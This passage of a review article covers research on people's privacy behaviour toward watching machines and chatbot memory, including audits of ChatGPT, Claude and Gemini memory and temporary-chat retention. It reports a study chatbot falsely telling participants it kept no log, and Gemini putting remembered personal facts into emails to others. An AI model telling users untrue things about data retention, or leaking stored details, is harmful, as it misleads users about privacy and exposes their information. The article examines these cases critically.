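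In the most relevant experiment that Calo cites, from 1996, Lee Sproull and colleagues asked people to test a career guidance program that put its questions either as text or through a talking face. They explained that the face was a simulation and that no human would see the answers. People who saw the face still presented themselves more favourably, revealed less and skipped parts of the survey. In a study from 2000, Raoul Rickenberg and Byron Reeves had people solve problems on websites with an animated character in the corner. A character that seemed to be reading a book made people more anxious, and one that seemed to follow what they did made them more anxious still. Yet people trusted the websites most when the character was monitoring them.

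Calo explains these reactions with the theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA), which holds that people automatically respond to social cues from a machine as they would to those from a person. Its founders reasoned that the human brain evolved when anything that behaved socially was alive, so familiarity with computers should make no difference. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 experiment in which a computer taught people some facts and displayed praise for its own teaching. In the original, people who rated the computer on the same machine scored it higher than people who rated it on another machine next door (5.6 against 4.5), as if to be polite. The original had only ten people in each group. Heyselaar tested 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

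Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. This weakens but doesn't refute Calo's claim that people won't get used to human-like machines, because the experiment deliberately used no face or voice, and the computer never called itself "I". Most assistants call themselves "I", so they give much stronger social cues.

### Pictures of eyes

Calo also cites a 2006 study in which people at a university paid more for their coffee when a picture of eyes rather than flowers hung above the honesty box. Later tests of this "watching eyes" effect have had mixed results. The British Psychological Society describes two meta-analyses that found no effect, one pooling 26 experiments on how much people gave and the other pooling 27 experiments on whether they gave anything. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pooled 216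 results on a wider range of behaviour and found a small effect, equivalent to raising the share of people who do something from 50% to about 56%.

The evidence from screens weighs against Calo's argument. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* (2016) tested several cues on people donating online, and none changed how much they gave. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, a 2021 replication with 355 people, also found no effect. But its participants who made their choices in public gave no more than the others, although they did feel more observed. We can learn little about pictures of eyes from a test in which even real observation makes no difference. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) also objects that many failed replications took place in settings where people knew they were in an experiment, whereas the original claim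 was about people going about their business.

Giving money is also very different from asking a question. What people reveal about themselves is closer to Calo's concern, and the evidence on that is somewhat better. *From robots to chatbots*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which users revealed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual cue. This fits Sproull and colleagues' result with a talking face.

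### An AI monitor that was only a name on a screen

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, studied how people respond when they believe software is monitoring them. They first asked 107 Americans to recall one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. On a scale from 1 to 7, people remembered feeling less autonomy under AI (2.81 versus 3.32) and a stronger wish to resist, for example by avoiding the monitoring or gaming it (3.54 versus 2.93). The two memories could involve very different situations, so Schlund and Zitek then put students under observation.

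In the next study, 157 students joined video calls and worked in groups on ideas for a theme park. Some groups heard that a research assistant would monitor and evaluate them, and others heard that an AI would. The AI appeared in the call as "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message saying it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. The students then had five minutes to think of attractions on their own. Students in the AI groups produced 6.07 ideas on average, compared with 8.37 in the research assistant groups. When Schlund and Zitek invited feedback, 31% of students in the AI groups criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the others.

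The human assistant had given the message aloud and then left, whereas the AI's message arrived in writing and its feed stayed in the call. A third study, with 117 students, removed these differences. Students monitored by the AI still produced fewer ideas than those monitored by the assistant (6.18 against 7.74) and felt less autonomy (3.91 against 4.61). Twelve per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with none of the assistant group.

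The "AI" was a Zoom account that the researchers had created, and it reprimanded every group after three minutes, whatever the group had done. As with the dummy camera, the effect came from what people believed about the watcher. The reason the students produced fewer ideas is less clear. Their lower sense of autonomy statistically accounted for the criticism but not for the drop in output, so they may have been uneasy or distracted rather than defiant. Neither study included an unmonitored group, so we can't tell whether the human watcher also reduced output.

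In the fourth study, 814 people imagined selling products by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. They expected less autonomy if software analysed the calls than if a person did, but only when the purpose was to evaluate them rather than to help them improve. They were also less inclined to quit if the company presented the monitoring as help, whether software or a person did it.

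### Why people sometimes prefer software

Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*. In five experiments, people accepted tracking more readily when only an algorithm analysed the data than when a person was involved. In the first, 117 students chose which version of an app would track them during a test, and 79% picked the algorithm over the human analyst. After the test, 17% of those who thought only an algorithm had tracked them mentioned worries about being judged, compared with 36% of those who thought a person was involved.

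In the second experiment, 215 business students considered two imaginary jobs at companies that used badges to track employees' social interactions. They preferred the company where an algorithm controlled the badges, and expected to feel less judged and more autonomous there. These two expectations statistically accounted for about two thirds of the preference.

People still don't seem to like being tracked by software. In the fourth experiment, 82% of those who imagined a company without tracking liked their situation there, compared with 47% of those who imagined being tracked by software and about 41% of those who imagined being tracked by a person. In the fifth, people who imagined tracking by software still expected to feel quite strongly judged, at 5.27 out of 7, compared with 5.81 for tracking by a person.

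Schlund and Zitek think the earlier results apply mainly when the tracking is meant to help people. That fits the fifth experiment, which also involved a call centre, because the tracking was optional and presented as a way to improve pay or health. It doesn't fit the third, in which Raveendhran and Fast had 1,101 people imagine wearing a badge and varied what the company would do with the data. The table compares the third experiment with Schlund and Zitek's call centre study.

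| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Purpose of the tracking | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Felt autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | Help to improve | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Willingness to accept (Raveendhran and Fast) | Company decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Willingness to accept (Raveendhran and Fast) | Feedback only | 3.28 | 2.81 |

In both experiments, people minded tracking less when it served only to give them feedback. But Raveendhran and Fast's participants preferred software even when the company would use the data for personnel decisions, so the purpose of the tracking can't fully explain that preference.

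The kind of behaviour under observation may matter too. The badges tracked how people dealt with colleagues, and it could be embarrassing to have someone in the personnel department look through that, an embarrassment that software avoids. In the theme park task, a student who fell silent might have been thinking hard, and one participant complained that the AI monitor had gone off while people were just trying to think. A human watcher might have made allowances, or at least the students may have expected one to. van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, also argue that this loss of context is a key reason workers comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it.

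This explanation is tentative, since the experiments also measured different things. Someone could feel more constrained by software watching them than by a colleague and still prefer the software. Both sets of experiments predate ChatGPT. People who now use software that can follow a long conversation may worry less that it will misread them.

### What people tell a machine

Older research on interviews supports the idea that software reduces the fear of judgment. Raveendhran and Fast cite a 1996 meta-analysis in which people revealed more in computer surveys than face to face, especially about sensitive matters. They also cite a 2014 study in which people were more willing to reveal sensitive information to a virtual interviewer they believed was automated. This is compatible with what Sproull and colleagues found. A face made people more guarded than text did, even though they knew no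 human was there, and believing a human was behind the face made them even more guarded.

Studies of today's chatbots are less consistent. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), nearly 1,900 people reported being moderately more comfortable and willing to share with a chatbot than with a human partner. Participants thought whichever kind of partner they chose was better at keeping confidences. Those who chose the chatbot also thought it far less judgmental than a person, while those who chose a human thought humans were no more judgmental than chatbots.

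Interviews suggest what the first group may be thinking. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), several people with mental health disorders were more willing to share sensitive thoughts with a language model than with a therapist. A participant in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) felt that the companion chatbot Replika offered more privacy than humans do, because there was no risk of it "telling somebody". That is a good reason not to fear gossip, but it doesn't rule out surveillance by the company that runs the chatbot.

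Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found that people were no more willing to disclose private information to a chatbot than to a doctor. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor face to face, 4.23 with a doctor by chat and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor by chat was not statistically significant. That comparison was also weak, because people in the doctor-by-chat group tended to agree that they had chatted with a machine (5.12 out of 7).

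People may also worry less about what they reveal than about whether anyone can trace it to them. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* (2025), a survey on sexual health chatbots, people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than identifying details.

### An assistant that seems both private and human

An AI assistant doesn't gossip with friends about its users, but it talks like a person. If these results apply to assistants, people will tell them things they would keep from a doctor, but become more guarded when an assistant seems like an acquaintance. Raveendhran and Fast warn that human-like features may revive the fear of judgment. Bringing up the blood-pressure tablets a user mentioned last month could have that effect, because an attentive neighbour might do the same.

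The relief of not being judged should also fade if users learn that employees may read their chats. Staff whose employer assessed them by their conversations with an assistant would fear being misread too, because a question asked out of curiosity or for a friend can be mistaken for a confession.

People who expect no judgment may reveal more information that someone could later use against them, like the staff reassured by a false notice about a hidden camera. Raveendhran and Fast caution that people who mind monitoring less when software does it may accept intrusive tracking without considering its longer-term risks.

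Calo proposes using the discomfort as a warning. A face or voice at the point where a company collects data could remind people that the company will use what they type, and might work better than a privacy policy that hardly anyone reads. Because this "visceral notice", as Calo calls it, works by making people uneasy, it could deter harmless questions along with risky ones. It might also backfire, since Rickenberg and Reeves found that people trusted a website more when a character was watching them.

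A plain text box with no personality would avoid the unease but would not reduce the data the provider stored. The same is true of a reply that leaves out the tablets. Calo wants people's sense of being observed to match what companies do with their data. A provider could do this by making its data collection more noticeable or by collecting no more than its users already assume.

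## ChatGPT's memory and how users react to it

If ChatGPT mentions a woman's blood-pressure tablets, she learns that it has kept one fact about her, but not what else it has kept or how to delete it. What ChatGPT keeps and how users can delete it have changed over time, because OpenAI has rebuilt the memory feature twice since launching it in 2024.

### From a list of notes to a background profile

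OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the current system, describes three versions:

1. **Saved memories (April 2024).** ChatGPT wrote short notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It could use these notes in later chats, but they went out of date once the trip was over.
2. **Reference to past chats (April 2025).** OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on a user's chat history and works out what to carry forward. The saved notes stayed in use alongside it.
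3. **The new dreaming system (June 2026).** The background process now combines material from many conversations into a profile and keeps revising it. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Paying users in the United States got this version first, with other countries and free accounts to follow over the next few weeks.

In 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's memory could now "reference all of your past chats". The programmer Simon Willison objected to the change in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). In January 2026, ChatGPT became better at finding specific details in old chats and began listing the chats it had used as sources, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*.

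Each version of ChatGPT's memory has required users to do less. Someone who typed "remember" knew that ChatGPT was saving something, but the background process works without such a request.

Replies can make it obvious that ChatGPT is drawing on the profile. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT begins by listing the user's known requirements, including strong air conditioning for sleep, and later suggests restaurants with proper tables because the user dislikes cramped solo seating. The itinerary is more useful than the generic one printed beside it, but a user who had forgotten mentioning the seating might wonder what else ChatGPT had stored.

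OpenAI evaluates memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays up to date. None of these criteria measures whether users hold back questions, so a user who received an excellent itinerary and then decided not to ask about something private would count as a success on all three.

### What users can see and delete

Users can review the profile on a page called the memory summary, where they can correct it or tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the summary as only a high-level view. It may leave out details that are less relevant, that OpenAI considers unsuitable for a summary, or that come from sources it doesn't display individually, which can include files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may also list sources under a reply, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer.

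The controls do less than their names suggest:

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves the user's history | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise replies | The original chat, and possibly a log of the memory for up to 30 days |
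| Turns off reference to chat history | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT derived from old chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes, and memory stops | The chats, which ChatGPT may use again if the user turns memory back on |

To remove the information about the tablets, the woman would have to delete the saved memory, as well as the chat and any file or email that mentions them. Even if she switched memory off, OpenAI could still use context for safety purposes in what it calls rare, high-risk situations. She could have avoided creating a memory by using a temporary chat, but she would have had to think of that beforehand.

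Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested how much the memory pages leave out. In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts with five assistants, posed as invented people and worked 83 personal facts into ordinary requests, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but kept the stored memory, and looked for the facts in several ways. For ChatGPT they found:

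| Where they looked | Facts found, out of 83 |
|---|---|
| The memory page | 33 |
| The answer to a general question, such as "What do you remember about me?" | 26 |
| Answers to a separate question about each fact | 59 |
| Any of these | 67 |

A user who checked the memory page would have seen about half of what ChatGPT could still use. Asking ChatGPT what it remembers, which OpenAI also suggests, revealed even less.

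The researchers then also deleted the stored memory, waited 48 hours and repeated their direct questions. ChatGPT still gave the right fact in 26.7% of its answers, compared with 35.0% before this deletion. OpenAI's deadlines for deletion run to 30 days, so the test shows that deletion is slow, but not that it fails. The test also casts some doubt on the first result, because if deleted chats can still affect replies two days later, some of the facts missing from the memory page may have come from those chats and not from a hidden store. OpenAI was also extending the new system to free accounts during these weeks, so it's unclear which version the researchers tested.

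Claude and Gemini also carry information between chats by default, but they store less than ChatGPT. In the same audit, Claude retained 26 of the 83 facts and listed 21 on its memory page, while Gemini retained 28 and listed none. After full deletion, both gave the right fact less often than ChatGPT when asked directly. Claude did so in 0.6% of answers and Gemini in none. Both stored more when Jarin and colleagues pasted in text that happened to contain words such as "remember". Claude then kept half of the identifiers it had previously ignored, including phone numbers and email addresses. Gemini could also send emails, and with suitable prompting it put 59 of the facts into messages to other people, although nobody had mentioned them in the current chat.

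### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT stores about real people rather than invented users. Eighty regular users obtained their ChatGPT histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and donated them for analysis. The histories of 65 users contained 2,050 memory entries, an average of about 32 each, and the other 15 users had none. Summaries of the study, including its own abstract, attribute the entries to all 80.

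The study covers saved memories, which the researchers found by searching for the messages ChatGPT sends to its memory tool. It doesn't cover the profile that the background process builds, and the data predate the system of June 2026. Its four main percentages rest on quite different measurements:

| Share | What it describes | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Entries that ChatGPT created unasked | They searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" |
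| 28% | Entries containing personal data | The model GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definition |
| 52% | Entries containing psychological information | GPT-4o looked for seven kinds of mental state |
| 84% | Grounding in what users said | They calculated how many of an entry's words also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories |

The 96% figure could be slightly too high because Dash and colleagues' example trigger words are all English, whereas 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But Garimella's larger analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, supports it. Of the 12,112 memories it examined from 766 users, ChatGPT had written 99.4% without any sign of a request. People still influence what ChatGPT saves through what they type, but they seldom decide that it should save something.

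The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes the 28% figure as the share of memories with sensitive personal data, but it also includes ordinary details such as names. Data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, appeared in 7% of entries. But 54% of participants had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about their health. GPT-4o's labels matched the human annotators' only 74% of the time in this part of the study.

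The health entries matter because OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). OpenAI's current help page has a weaker message, that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. A user who relied on the earlier statement would have had good reason to be surprised by a mention of blood-pressure tablets.

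Most of these entries were less intimate than the label "psychological information" suggests. Nearly three quarters of them recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals. About 7% of all entries mentioned emotions, for example that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Garimella similarly judged about 65% of memories to be mundane, such as a liking for concise answers, though that was a quick first analysis with labels from a language model. In the same analysis, more than a quarter of users had memories containing identifying details about other people, such as a spouse's employer or a child's age, which those people can't see or delete.

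The 84% overlap is weak evidence that memories are accurate, because common words will turn up somewhere in a long chat history and an entry can score well by repeating an earlier mistaken entry. When Dash and colleagues compared entries only with the message that had triggered them, the overlap fell to 47%. They also used a better measure, asking GPT-4o whether each entry followed from the user's history. GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had said, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the unsupported entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. Others slightly overstated what the user had said. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana."

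### Rewording a question before sending it

Dash and colleagues also built a tool called Attribution Shield, which helps users control what ChatGPT saves about them. Before a user sends a question, the tool predicts the memory that ChatGPT might write, warns about anything sensitive in it, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

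The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 questions that had led to memories. Two of them judged that, depending on the version of the tool, 96% to 100% of the new wordings revealed less about the user and 87% to 91% still served the user's purpose. These results are promising, but the test was very small and the researchers were judging their own tool.

A reworded question still goes into OpenAI's logs, attached to the user's account. Someone who asks every week about quitting cannabis will be easy to profile however impersonal the wording. Some questions also need the personal details, as when a patient lists her symptoms and blood results and asks whether she might have diabetes. The warnings could also make people feel watched, and Dash and colleagues did not test how users react to them.

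### What users think ChatGPT keeps

Many users don't know what there is to protect. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly young students, about chatbot memory and ChatGPT's in particular. They found several ideas of how it works:

- Some believed that memory lasts only as long as the chat window is open.
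- Others thought their chats went into the model's training data and became part of what it knows.
- A third group, often with some technical background, imagined the system summarising what they wrote and storing the important points separately.
- Many said they didn't know, including one AI researcher who had never used the feature.

The third idea is closest to the truth. The first leaves people unguarded, because they think nothing is kept after they close the window. The second confuses memory with training, but it has some basis, since OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

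Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They saw its memory as permanent, detailed, accurate and unemotional, unlike a person's. They did not reject the feature altogether, because they also thought it could help build a relationship. They wanted to see more of what it stored and have more control over it.

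Memory controls are of little use to people who doubt that they work. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said of deleting a memory, "I remain skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database." The audit suggests that this doubt is reasonable, at least for the first few days after deletion. Users can't check from inside the app, because a deleted memory and a hidden one look the same there.

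### When recall is welcome

People value memory most when it saves them from repeating themselves. Students told Zhang and colleagues that they liked not having to explain a long assignment again, and one thought a chatbot that knew them would give "a sense of closeness". Users may even welcome ChatGPT remembering medical details. Axios describes a woman who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, but ChatGPT added a fifth because of lab results the woman had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

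The complaints concern information that the chatbot uses in the wrong context or that the user never gave it. A doctoral student found that old questions about combustion affected answers about an unrelated course. Another participant compared having a chatbot infer things about them to "running naked". In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built chatbots for emotional support, one participant did not want a bad mood from one conversation brought up in the next. Six others hoped the chatbot would keep a full record, and one suggested blocking some memories temporarily, because people can become more ready to revisit them over time.

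Recall can be unwelcome even when it helps with the task. The tablets were relevant to the recipe, and mentioning them may have improved the reply, but the woman was put off by the thought of her next question turning up in some later reply. A provider that judges each mention by its usefulness at that moment will miss this harm.

Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed already left out bank details, unpublished research or political views, or deleted identifying details before pasting in a text. One rejected memory and wanted every request handled independently. Another habitually started afresh, but mainly because ChatGPT kept applying an outdated instruction to some code, so such workarounds don't always reflect fear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system's ability to infer unstated facts may lead users to censor themselves, but they did not measure this effect.

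### People who confide anyway

Surveys make widespread self-censorship look less likely. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), asked 211 regular chatbot users in the UK which of eight steps they had taken to protect their privacy. On average, they had taken 1.4. The most common step was deleting the chat history, at 31%, while 27% had removed sensitive information from a prompt. Only 7% had opted out of having their chats used for training. About four in five were at least slightly willing to tell a chatbot about their health if the task called for it.

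Part of this calm rested on mistaken beliefs about deletion. About 76% expected a deleted chat to be permanently erased immediately, although OpenAI normally keeps deleted chats for 30 days. About 43% thought that deleting their chats would also, within days, remove what the model had learned from them, which current methods can't reliably do. People who wrongly believe they can erase what they tell ChatGPT have less reason to withhold it.

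The eight steps also omit the most relevant behaviour, deciding not to ask. When Malki and colleagues asked people to describe solutions in their own words, 67 recommended protecting oneself, mostly by limiting what one reveals, including by not using chatbots for sensitive purposes at all. Some who held back got worse answers, which one participant called "too generic". The survey also recruited only people who used a chatbot at least monthly, so it could not include anyone who avoided chatbots completely out of fear.

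The other survey comes from DuckDuckGo, which offers an anonymous chatbot service alongside its search engine. Its *Survey* covered 1,944 American adults in June 2026. Of those who used AI, 32% said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Among self-described enthusiasts, the figure was 56%.

The company benefits if people worry about what they have told other chatbots, and some of its wording makes the results sound more dramatic. In one place it reports that 43% of parents who use AI had told AI something they had "never shared with another person", but elsewhere the same figure covers only things they had not told people on a list, such as doctors, friends and parents. The question is also broad enough that someone who asked a chatbot about a rash before mentioning it to a friend could say yes. Even so, the result fits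 the earlier finding that people who choose a chatbot over a human expect the chatbot to be less judgmental.

These surveys are evidence against the claim that most users feel watched when they talk to an assistant, but weaker evidence on whether those who do feel watched hold back. Only 25% of DuckDuckGo's respondents knew that courts or police can demand AI chats, and 43% knew none of six facts about how companies store, review or hand over conversations. Many people may be confiding because they don't know who could read what they write. Others know and carry on, like the participant in the UK survey who felt that avoiding the app would offer no protection. The same person can confide one thing and withhold another, and neither survey covered both.

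### Has anyone counted the questions?

No published study appears to have measured whether memory makes people ask an assistant fewer questions or word them differently. In the interviews, people describe what they do, and in the surveys, they report whether they have ever taken a precaution. *Assessing Cybersecurity Awareness of ChatGPT's New Memory Feature* surveyed mainly college students about how concern about memory had changed their behaviour, but it also relied on self-reports.

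The closest to a direct measurement is a small experiment on privacy warnings. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) recorded what ten computer science students typed into a copy of ChatGPT while summarising texts and drafting emails. The students did not know the study was about privacy. In the first session, they concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for the personal details in the material. In the second, whenever they tried to send a message containing details such as a name or an address, a panel appeared with options to remove or disguise them. The students then protected more of the information, sometimes by hand.

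This shows that people will change a prompt when a notice interrupts them and makes the change easy, but we can learn little from it about memory. The warning session always came second, so practice may have contributed to the result, and the students were handling invented data. Nezhad and colleagues set the tasks, so nobody could respond by dropping a question. A user also loses nothing by removing a stranger's address from an email, but she may not get the right answer if she leaves out a symptom.

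Donated chat histories could provide better evidence, because they show what people asked before and after ChatGPT first brought up something personal. Simply comparing the two periods would mislead, since someone who gets a good answer about a rash has no reason to ask again. But the new memory system launched in stages, so researchers could compare paying users in the United States, who had it first, with paying users elsewhere in the weeks before they got it, and check whether sensitive questions became rarer only among the US users. This comparison would still leave out chats that worried users had deleted, and people willing to donate their histories are probably less worried than most.

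## A chatbot that says it will forget

People sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they would not tell a friend, because they expect never to meet the stranger again. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested whether a chatbot can have the same effect by saying it will forget the conversation.

Researchers recruited 127 Americans online for two chats about a day apart, each typically lasting about three minutes. The chatbot introduced itself to 63 of them as a friendly stranger. It said it knew nothing about them and would not remember what they told it, so it would be free from prior judgement. To the other 64, it introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember them and get to know them better. On the second day, the companion's page also showed the first day's conversation.

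Both chatbots asked the same questions. One session was about tastes, such as favourite books and recipes. The other was about loneliness, including losses and broken relationships that still hurt. Half the participants began with tastes and half with loneliness.

### Comfort and the order of the questions

After each chat, participants rated from 1 to 7 how comfortable they had felt revealing personal things:

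| Topic and day | Stranger | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, first day | 5.92 | 5.20 |
| Loneliness, second day | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Tastes, first day | 5.66 | 5.88 |
| Tastes, second day | 6.11 | 5.69 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant, and the true gap could be anything from 0.14 to 1.31 points. (The text of the paper gives the stranger's score in that row as 5.96, but the 5.92 in its table fits this range better.)

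The companion's average of 5.20 is the lowest of the eight, and the other seven lie between 5.66 and 6.11. The difference may therefore have arisen because the companion put people off by asking about loneliness too soon, rather than because the stranger put them at ease. One participant who met the companion said that less personal questions at the start would have made them more willing to open up. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because every chatbot in it mentioned memory.

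Across both sessions, the two groups did not differ significantly in comfort, in how honest they said they had been, or in how much they wrote. Self-rated honesty averaged about 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for a difference. People wrote more to the stranger (84 words against 71), but length varied so much between participants that this could be due to chance.

When people discussed their tastes first, they were more interested in continuing to talk to the companion than to the stranger, by 5.48 to 4.43 on the first day and 5.24 to 4.27 on the second. Forgetting seems to reduce rapport. One participant found the stranger's lack of memory refreshing but thought it prevented a relationship from developing.

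The main result is fairly weak. Only about 32 people in each group began with each topic, and Cox and colleagues made many comparisons. The p-value of 0.016 would miss the usual threshold after a strict correction for just the four rows of the table. The ratings also describe how people felt about what they revealed, not how much they revealed. Because the chatbot chose the questions, nobody could decide not to ask one, as the woman with the blood-pressure tablets did.

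### The stranger's log

Before the main questions, the stranger added, "As a reminder, I won't keep log of our conversation." This was untrue, because Cox and colleagues logged every message to both chatbots to help fix technical faults and to count words, although they did not inspect what people had written. The software also put each answer into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote a sympathetic line in reply.

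The researchers thus collected the same kind of data from both groups and varied only what they told participants. On the first day, the companion had no earlier conversation to refer to, so the gap in comfort came from the chatbots' descriptions of themselves. Those descriptions differed in more than memory, since the companion offered closeness and the stranger offered freedom from judgement. But participants often mentioned memory when they explained their answers. "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info," one wrote. Another was happy to answer honestly because they wrongly believed that nobody had collected and saved their thoughts.

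The stranger is the reverse of the dummy camera because it recorded people who thought they weren't being recorded. The participants probably came to no harm. But a company that wanted more intimate data could also have its chatbot say it will forget, with the same danger as the manager's false notice about the hidden camera.

Part of what the stranger chatbot said was true. It did not use the first conversation in the second, but the researchers kept a copy. "I won't remember" and "I won't keep a log" sound like the same promise, and participants had no way to discover that only the first was true.

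A follow-up experiment could separate the two. One group would hear nothing about memory, another would hear truthfully that the chatbot will not remember, and a third would also hear that the company keeps a copy for 30 days. If the third group was less comfortable than the second, some of the second group's comfort would have come from believing that no copy existed. The researchers could also let people choose their own questions and count how many asked about something sensitive.

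A promise to forget may also lead people to expect an intimate conversation. The stranger asked one participant only about their tastes, and the participant remarked that it had promised not to save the conversation and then asked for nothing they would consider a secret. A private mode in a real product could similarly lead users to think it is the right place for secrets, whatever happens to the text afterwards.

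### What real temporary modes keep

Most large assistants now offer a temporary or incognito mode. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026).

| Mode | What the provider promises | How long it keeps the chat | Who may still have access |
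|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | No entry in the history, no new memories, no use for training | Up to 30 days | OpenAI, for safety purposes, and some employers on Enterprise accounts |
| Claude incognito chat | No entry in the history or memory, no use for training | 30 days by default | Anthropic, and account owners on Team and Enterprise plans |
| Gemini temporary chat | No use for training or personalisation | 72 hours | Google, including human reviewers who help protect the company and its users |
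| Meta's Incognito Chat | No saved conversation, and messages that disappear by default | Not saved | Nobody, according to Meta |

The retention periods have exceptions. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a chat's text for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven if automated systems flag the chat as breaking Anthropic's rules. For business accounts, Anthropic states explicitly that it can keep a flagged incognito chat beyond the 30 days. Google keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them, but doesn't make clear whether this includes temporary chats.

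ChatGPT can use existing memories in a temporary chat unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. A woman who missed that setting could open a temporary chat to ask about an embarrassing symptom and get a reply that mentions her blood-pressure tablets. In incognito mode, Claude doesn't use its memory of the user, but it can still access the preferences and writing styles they have set.

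News coverage can make these modes sound more thorough than they are. TechRadar's *You have to pay Claude to remember you* said in its headline that the AI "will forget your conversations for free", and praised incognito mode as somewhere to ask embarrassing questions without fear that Claude would bring them up later. That is accurate about Claude's replies, but a reader could easily conclude that no copy of the conversation remains.

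*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares five chatbot services. Every provider reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the interface itself. Christakis, a law professor, argues that this lack of clear information leads some people to censor themselves and others to reveal too much. The experiment with the stranger illustrates the second danger.

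Users may also disagree with a provider about what they have consented to. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation isn't specific to temporary chats.

### A deadline that a court suspended

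In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. The *New York Times* and other news outlets were suing the company over copyright. Wang wanted to know whether users were disproportionately likely to delete chats that contained evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

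The order covered temporary chats as well as deleted ones. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI complied immediately but did not publicly notify users for more than three weeks. During that time, someone who opened a temporary chat had good reason to think the copy would be gone within a month, and would have seen nothing on their screen to suggest otherwise.

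OpenAI fought the order, and its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company said it would still store some data from April to September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

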